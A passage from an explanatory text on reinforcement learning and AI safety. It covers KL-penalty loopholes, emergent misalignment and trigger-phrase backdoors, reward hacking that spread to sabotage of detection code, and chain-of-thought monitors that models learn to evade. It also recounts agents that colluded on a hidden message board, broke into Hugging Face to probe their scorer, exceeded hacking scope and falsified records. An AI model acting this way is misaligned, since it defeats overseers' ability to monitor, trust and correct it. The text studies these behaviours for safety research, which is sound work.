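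More recently, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) used KL divergence to train a final model from more than ten specialist models, each fine-tuned and then trained on reward. The final model generated its own text and learned to match the specialists' probabilities for it by minimising KL(final model, specialist). This resembles DAgger, with the specialists as the experts. It keeps the final model close to the specialists, but they were trained on reward, so it provides no direct link to human behaviour.

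### What an imitator cannot rule out

Even a strong penalty for departing from a fixed reference model has a weakness, because the reference model only approximates the people it imitates and a reward-trained agent can exploit the difference. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) set out to demonstrate this in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*.

The robot in the room with three squares shows how this happens. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* gives a formula for a cloned policy that adds one imaginary example of each action to the real ones:

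π(a | s) = (times the person took a in s + 1) / (visits to s + number of actions)

If the person was in square B 98 times and went forward every time, the clone goes forward with probability 99/101, goes back with probability 1/101, and waits with probability 1/101. It can't give going back or waiting a probability of zero, because 98 observations don't prove that the person would never do either. In a square the person never visited, the formula gives each of the three actions a probability of 1/3.

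Suppose a badly chosen reward now favors going back. If the robot always goes back, its KL divergence from the clone is ln 101 ≈ 4.6 nats at B but only ln 3 ≈ 1.1 nats in the unfamiliar square. If the person would never go back, the robot's KL divergence from the person is infinite in both cases. Cloning makes KL(person, clone) small, and the penalty makes KL(agent, clone) small, but neither makes KL(agent, person) small.

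### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this for an ideal imitator that uses the Solomonoff prior, the same weighting in favour of short programs that Christiano's argument uses.

For any program that predicts people well, and any event that has never happened, a slightly longer program makes the same predictions until the event occurs and then predicts actions that earn almost as much reward as possible. The recordings provide no evidence against the longer program, because both programs make the same predictions up to the event. If the change adds 20 bits, the longer program has about a millionth of the original's weight. This is true for every program the imitator considers, so when the event occurs, the imitator assigns a probability of about one in a million to a switch to seeking reward. An agent that makes this switch incurs a total penalty of at most ln 2²⁰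 ≈ 13.9 nats, however long it continues to act.

By the theorem, whenever something unprecedented happens, there is a policy that earns nearly the highest possible expected reward while its total KL divergence from the imitator stays below a fixed limit. The limit depends on how much code it takes to describe the event and the reward, a constant, and a technical term, but not on how safely the demonstrators behaved. An agent can also imitate people until a suitable event occurs and only then use the KL divergence that the limit allows.

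More training data helps very little. It will include some of the simple events, but new ones keep occurring. The event used in the proof is as simple as reaching a certain time step, and such events can still occur late because many large numbers, such as a billion, have short descriptions.

Several assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to real systems. Nobody can build the ideal imitator, since it would have to consider every program. The calculation of expected reward relies on the imitator's predictions of the world. The limit also includes a technical term, which the researchers acknowledge is harder to interpret. It is the length of a program that computes the product of the target reward and the probability of everything that has happened so far. If this term is large, the limit is loose and the theorem is weaker. The theorem also shows only that such a policy exists, so an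 agent must be capable enough to find it. The researchers take from earlier work the separate premise that a policy with nearly maximal reward would be dangerous.

Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, which measures the difference between probabilities rather than their ratio, would be worse. Even if the reference policy copied the demonstrator perfectly, the only actions to become more likely would be those that earn the most reward. KL divergence at least rules out any action to which the reference policy gives a probability of zero.

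### A teacher that learns to say nothing

To test whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an openly available language model trained only to predict text, played the student. A small network rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received this rating as its reward. Mixtral also served as the teacher's reference model.

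The researchers first tried an ordinary penalty with a fixed β, but no value they tried worked. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the penalty no longer restrained it, and when the penalty was strong enough to prevent this, the agent learned nothing. They therefore built a policy that could not exceed a set KL budget over the whole 256-token conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned much less than the others.

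With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Silence earned more overall because rewards add up over the conversation and silent exchanges are shorter. If a friendly exchange took 50 tokens and earned 0.9, five of them would fill 250 tokens and earn 4.5, while 25 silent exchanges of 10 tokens would fill the same space and earn 12.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies. With 10 nats, it could not reach complete silence but used most of them moving towards it.

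Most of the KL divergence from staying silent came in the first few replies. After several empty lines, Mixtral itself predicts more empty lines, so continuing adds almost no divergence. The theorem relies on the same pattern, in which a one-time increase in KL divergence produces a lasting change in behaviour. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation without raising the limit on total KL divergence, the average per token halved, but empty replies were about as frequent as before with a limit of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. KL divergence per token can therefore be low even when behaviour has changed completely, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total.

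Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of conversations and chose the teacher played by the untrained Mixtral over the 10-nat agent 84.7 per cent of the time and over the 20-nat agent 88.7 per cent of the time. It also rated Mixtral's teaching more complex or unpredictable in 71 and 96 per cent of the pairs, respectively. GPT-3.5-turbo was already a dated judge in 2024, and no people rated the conversations, but a teacher who never speaks is clearly bad at teaching.

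A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour that Mixtral would produce once in about 22,000 (e¹⁰) conversations. The researchers guess that real teachers fall silent like this less often, though they did not examine Mixtral's training data. If they are right, the agent's behaviour was further from that of people than from that of the model that imitates them, as the theory predicts.

The experiment confirmed only part of the argument. According to the theory, policies with nearly maximal reward are simple because they maximise reward, but silence is simple for other reasons. The agent also did not wait for an unprecedented event, and nothing catastrophic happened. The reward was easy to exploit, and a designer who noticed the silence could give empty replies no points. The agent might then use its budget to exploit some other loophole, but the researchers did not test this.

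Later work on training methods gives the argument some support. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that KL(new, reference) does not penalise a model for abandoning most of what the reference can do. A model can therefore collapse onto a few shortcuts with little penalty if the reference already contains them. *CARE-RFT* makes the seemingly opposite criticism that the penalty has no upper limit and blocks useful new reasoning. Both can be right, because the penalty is very large for a token that has almost no probability under the reference, but small for a habit that is merely unusual under it.

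*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that periodically resetting the reference to the current model gave better results than weakening the penalty, perhaps because it kept the model in a region where the reward model was still accurate. This complicates the case against moving the reference. Resetting helps against a flawed reward model, but it gives up the fixed link to human behaviour. Cohen and colleagues would keep that link and use the cautious imitator that asks for help as the reference, though nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models.

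### When the examples are bad

Even a penalty that works perfectly preserves only what the reference model has learned, which may include bad conduct. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered coding requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

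One control experiment kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a computer security class, and the model did not become misaligned. The code alone therefore can't explain the effect, which depended on what the code implied about the assistant's intentions. In another version of the training data, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The model trained on it gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

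Researchers at OpenAI later found a pattern of activity in such models that they called a toxic persona. In ordinary text it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the misalignment. This suggests that a model trained on many people's writing can imitate many kinds of author, and that training on the insecure code made it more likely to imitate a malicious one. As with the teacher that fell silent, training amplified behaviour to which the original model gave a low probability.

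Bad traits can also spread through examples that look harmless. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the lists. The copy named the owl its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before fine-tuning. When the numbers came from a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, the copy gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 per cent of questions, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

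The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different origins, so the numbers probably didn't carry a message that any model could read. Cloud and colleagues prove that if two networks start from the same weights, one small training step towards the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. Models often share a starting point in practice. For example, the specialist models behind DeepSeek-V3.2 all came from one base model and generated training data for the final model. If a specialist had picked up a bad trait from its reward, filtering its answers might not have kept the trait out of the final model.

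### From cheating on tests to sabotage

A model can acquire such a trait without any bad examples from people. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training. They first gave it documents describing ways to cheat, such as making a program exit early with a signal that all tests passed. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where these tricks worked.

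As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in tests that had nothing to do with cheating. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about hiding its goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of runs. The usual safety training, which uses chat-like prompts, made the model behave well in chats, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested a model only on prompts like those used in its safety training would miss this kind of misbehaviour.

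MacDiarmid and colleagues found that preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable all helped. With the last method, called inoculation prompting, the model still cheated nearly every time, but the other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Like the security class in Betley and colleagues' experiment, the instruction changed what the behaviour implied about the model. Both experiments varied the reason given for bad conduct, so they don't show whether explaining good conduct works better than demonstrating it.

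The documents about cheating helped the model learn to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would lead to sabotage. Inoculation also doesn't stop the cheating, so developers who use it still have to repair their tests if they want programs that work.

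## What the reasoning and internals of language-model agents reveal

Anthropic's researchers had deliberately trained their model on tasks where cheating worked. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents misbehaved on a much larger scale without anyone intending it. During a test of their hacking skills, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The main independent account of the agents' motives is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They could study the agents' motives because the agents had written out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, as they worked.

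The investigators had two main sets of records. One contained over 70,000 messages and files that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged on an improvised message board. The other contained about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, each with the actions and reasoning of a single agent. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Around 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

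### What the agents were after

The test asked each agent to exploit one specified flaw in a piece of software. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be exploited that way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out the answers the automatic scorer required. But they had read a paper about the test and expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject answers obtained the wrong way. METR infers that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

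OpenAI's scorer did not check transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Their decision to attack another company instead would be hard to explain from their actions alone. A method that infers goals from behaviour has the same difficulty with a driver who takes a longer route because she doesn't know the shorter one. In this case, the agents' written reasoning revealed the mistaken belief behind their decision.

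To measure how common each motive was, the investigators had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. An attacker could have several motives.

| Motive expressed in the reasoning | Attackers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
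| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 per cent of the attackers were motivated mainly by the scorer and about 30 per cent by solutions or other agents' attempts, though the two motives were often hard to separate. Many attackers had no clear idea how the attack would help, and they joined even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task.

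### What the records could not settle

METR writes only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by interest in the scorer, and is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones. People could not have read so much text in six days, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The investigators also had no time to check the counts in the table carefully. Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had plainly acted deceptively. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it lied to them.

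The transcripts covered just over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. In about 7 per cent of them, agents falsified some records of their own actions, though every case the investigators found was a small test. The agents did not seem to try to falsify their reasoning. This may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning, so the agents may not have learned to expect a scorer to read it.

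The agreed scope of the investigation did not include how training had produced this behaviour. One researcher pointed out that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they followed one another's instructions. The investigation also did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

An experiment could have tested the inferred motive. If the agents attacked because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts, then agents that knew it would not read them should have submitted their answers and stopped. But the investigators could not run this experiment because OpenAI had deactivated the internal model after the incident. Their conclusion about the motive therefore rests only on what the agents wrote and did.

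### Why written reasoning is informative but incomplete

A language model's layers can do only a limited amount of calculation for each token. The model can carry out longer calculations by writing down intermediate results, which become part of its input. Reinforcement learning encourages this writing when it leads to more correct answers, as happened with DeepSeek's R1-Zero. When a model solves a problem that it couldn't solve without writing, some of the text must carry information that the answer depends on.

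However, a reward for correct answers does not require the model's written reasoning to be complete or honest. A model can settle on an answer internally and then write a plausible justification. Suppose a question includes a remark that a professor favours answer C, and the model chooses C with an argument from physics that does not mention the professor. If the model chooses A when a researcher removes the remark, the remark influenced its original answer.

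In 2025 Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic used this kind of test with six types of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. They also trained models in settings where a hint always pointed to the answer that earned the reward, even when that answer was wrong. The models learned to exploit the hint on nearly every question, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time. Both models are now old, and the tests used multiple-choice questions, which a model may be able to answer without much written reasoning. Still, the results show that a model not mentioning an influence is weak evidence that there was none.

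A researcher can also test the reasoning text by altering a step and checking whether the answer changes. Replacing "cup" with "towel" in a robot's written subtask is the same kind of intervention.

### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

In 2025, Bowen Baker, who had led the VPT project on *Minecraft*, and others at OpenAI studied a reasoning model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. They used GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, to monitor it. GPT-4o caught 95 per cent of the cheating when it could read the model's reasoning, compared with 60 per cent when it saw only the actions and outputs. The reasoning helped so much because the model often wrote explicitly that it intended to cheat.

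The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, so the model lost points for reasoning that revealed cheating. This reduced cheating at first. With further training, the model went back to cheating often but no longer wrote about it, and the monitor missed most cases.

Suppose the model cannot solve a task honestly, a successful cheat earns 1 point, and revealing the cheat loses 1 point. An honest attempt and open cheating both score 0, while hidden cheating scores 1. The penalty therefore teaches the model to hide its cheating unless something else removes the advantage of cheating. Baker et al. recommended that developers avoid strong training pressure on the reasoning, even if the model behaves somewhat worse as a result, so that the reasoning remains useful for monitoring.

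### Less informative reasoning in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its misconduct is harder for a monitor to detect. In the tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, reads the record and answers a question about it, such as whether a planted hint changed Astra's answer. The monitor's score is the share of true cases it catches multiplied by the share of other cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent would score 0.72, while one that flags everything would score zero because it clears nothing.

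Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was often short and sometimes empty, which left out evidence the monitor needed. The difference mostly disappeared when the two models' reasoning was equally long, but it remained in two tests where a planted cue shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave a rationale that appeared independent of the cue. In one of these tests, which used health questions, Astra's final answers acknowledged the cue more often than Sol's did, so a monitor could learn more from them than from Sol's, even though Astra's reasoning had become less informative.

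Astra can also do much harder tasks without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can complete this way may have become about ten times longer, measured by how long they take people. Fewer tasks now require written reasoning, which weakens the main reason for expecting that reasoning to be informative. When testers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

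OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning in training, so the decline is probably not a simple repeat of Baker's result. Astra also became better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning as reinforcement learning went on, and OpenAI is still investigating why. The company is quite confident that changes to the network's architecture are not the cause. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more calculation before writing anything. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps.

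The company released Astra because other tests indicated that it breaks safety and security rules less often than Sol. For example, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Fewer flags can mean less misconduct or poorer detection. If two models each misbehaved 100 times and a monitor caught 80 cases from the first and 40 from the second, the second would receive half as many flags without behaving any better. Poorer detection is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since highly destructive actions are usually obvious without reading the model's reasoning. Poorer detection matters more for subtle misconduct, such as deliberately doing poor work on safety research.

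An agent may consider the limits of its task in its reasoning and still exceed them. The AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges and examined a set of runs in which it was especially likely to exceed its permitted scope. Astra considered the scope in its reasoning in every one of these runs, but often still attacked targets outside it. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, such behaviour fell from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500. This suggests that clearer instructions can prevent much of it, although Astra often raised the possibility in its reasoning that the environment was simulated.

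The reasoning can also show when a safety test is unreliable. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misconduct in its tests were not substantial evidence about how Astra behaves elsewhere.

### What reinforcement learning changes inside a model

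Written reasoning is only one output of a language model, so researchers also study its internal activity. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's internal activity before, during and after training on mathematics problems. The main model studied was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model with 1.5 billion weights.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe another network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Apart from a constant, the description has the form

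activity ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction in the network's activity, and each z is the current strength of that feature. There were 12,288 features, of which only 32 could be active at a time. The researchers trained one autoencoder on activity from all 13 saved versions of the model, so that features could be compared across training. With a separate autoencoder for each stage, feature 4,974 at the start of training would have been unrelated to feature 4,974 at the end. The change in a feature is its average strength at the end minus its average strength at the start.

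Most of the change was in about ten features, and it was largest in the layers near the output. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps. Those that grew weaker responded more to the objects and units in the problem and to connecting text.

The researchers then added the strengthened features to the original model's activity, without any reinforcement learning. Because the reward had required both a correct answer and a particular format, they measured the two separately.

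| Model | Correct answer in the required format | Correct answer in any format | Any answer in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Original with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

Like training, the intervention mainly made the model present its answers in the required format. The differences in the middle column are too small to show that either one improved the mathematics. According to the paper's abstract, the intervention recovered around 80 per cent of the gain, but in these figures it recovered slightly more than the whole gain on the rewarded measure. Adding random directions did not have the same effect, and adding the features too strongly ruined the answers.

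A further test used 29 problems that a related model got wrong before training and right afterwards. When the untrained model tried each problem 64 times, it solved all 29 at least once. Training had therefore made the model more likely to produce correct solutions that it could already reach. Training the main model for another 2,000 steps raised its accuracy in any format from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent.

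Du and colleagues also identified a set of features involved in arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered its accuracy on one set of problems from 35.8 to 24.2 per cent, while removing a set of formatting features had little effect. But strengthening the arithmetic features in the untrained model gained only about 6 of the 34 percentage points that training had added in that test. The trained model relies on these features, but they do not explain how it does arithmetic. The removal tests gave clear results only for the small model and were inconclusive for versions with 3 and 7 billion weights.

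The features also helped interpret an apparent collapse. In one long training run, the model's answers to its training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9, while the reward stayed high. The model had learned to give only the final answer, which the researchers classify as reward hacking. It still wrote normal solutions to new problems, and the arithmetic features remained active, so it had not lost its general ability.

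However, researchers who rank features by their average change could easily miss a dangerous habit. If training created a feature that reached a strength of 5 on one prompt in 10,000, its average would rise by only 0.0005. To notice it, researchers would have to include prompts that activate it.

### Predicting a web agent's mistakes

An agent's task is harder to analyse than a mathematics problem because each action changes the situation it faces next. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a common mistake in which an agent tries to use something that is not on a web page. In their example, an agent looking for a used car tries to type into a search box that does not exist, when it should click a link marked "Shop".

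In one study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct operated on live websites and received a list of the available actions at every step. Across 300 runs, 32.6 per cent of its 2,071 actions were not on the list.

A probe could predict these mistakes before the model had written any tokens. Given one faulty and one valid action, it gave the faulty one a higher risk score 80 per cent of the time. The researchers also trained a second probe on the model's activity just before it names the part of the page to use, then shifted the activity along the direction this probe had found. The shift corrected 85 per cent of the faulty actions but made 7 per cent of the valid ones faulty. At these rates, the number of mistakes in 1,000 actions would fall from 326 to about 96.

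This is strong evidence that the direction affects the choice. But when the same actions appeared as a numbered list instead of in JSON, the probe was much less accurate and the shift had much less effect. The direction apparently depended partly on the format and partly on whatever leads the model to invent an action.

Aghzal and colleagues also tried to find the parts of the network responsible for the mistakes. Their best combination of changes to components corrected only 8.9 per cent of the mistakes and spoiled 2.4 per cent of the valid actions. The inputs that mattered varied. Scrambling the list of actions could change the model's choice, but if the model had used the same part of the page earlier, it could recover the name from its record of past actions. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text revealed no features that clearly explained the mistakes.

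The researchers therefore conclude that they can predict and often prevent the mistake, but cannot explain how the model comes to make it. An engineer can also fix this particular fault more simply, with a short program that compares each action with the list, rejects any that is missing and prompts the agent to choose again. The probe would be more useful for mistakes that no program can check so easily, but the labelled examples it needs are also harder to collect for those mistakes.

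### From explanation to prevention

In the Hugging Face case, the full explanation came after the damage, but there was an earlier warning in a transcript from 26 June, which contains an agent's reasoning about a message board that other agents had set up. OpenAI started a security investigation on 5 July because the agents' heavy traffic had caused an outage. The company fixed the flaw that had given agents administrator access and replaced the server, which erased the board. The repair had not changed the agents' readiness to use a message board, and they had created new ones by 8 July, a day after testing resumed.

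The internal model was deactivated because of what it had done, not because inspection had found a fault in advance. OpenAI did find the decline in Astra's monitorability before release, but released the model because of its results in other tests.

OpenAI now monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever Astra uses tools inside the company, and alerts staff who can stop the work. It has added similar monitoring for customers. Such monitoring could stop an attack while an agent is still planning it, provided that the agent writes its plan down. The company says it will not accept a decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations, but it has not said what the limit is.

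One alternative under consideration is to monitor an agent's internal activity. The web-agent study suggests that engineers would have to retest such a monitor whenever they changed the format of the agent's input, even if the model stayed the same.
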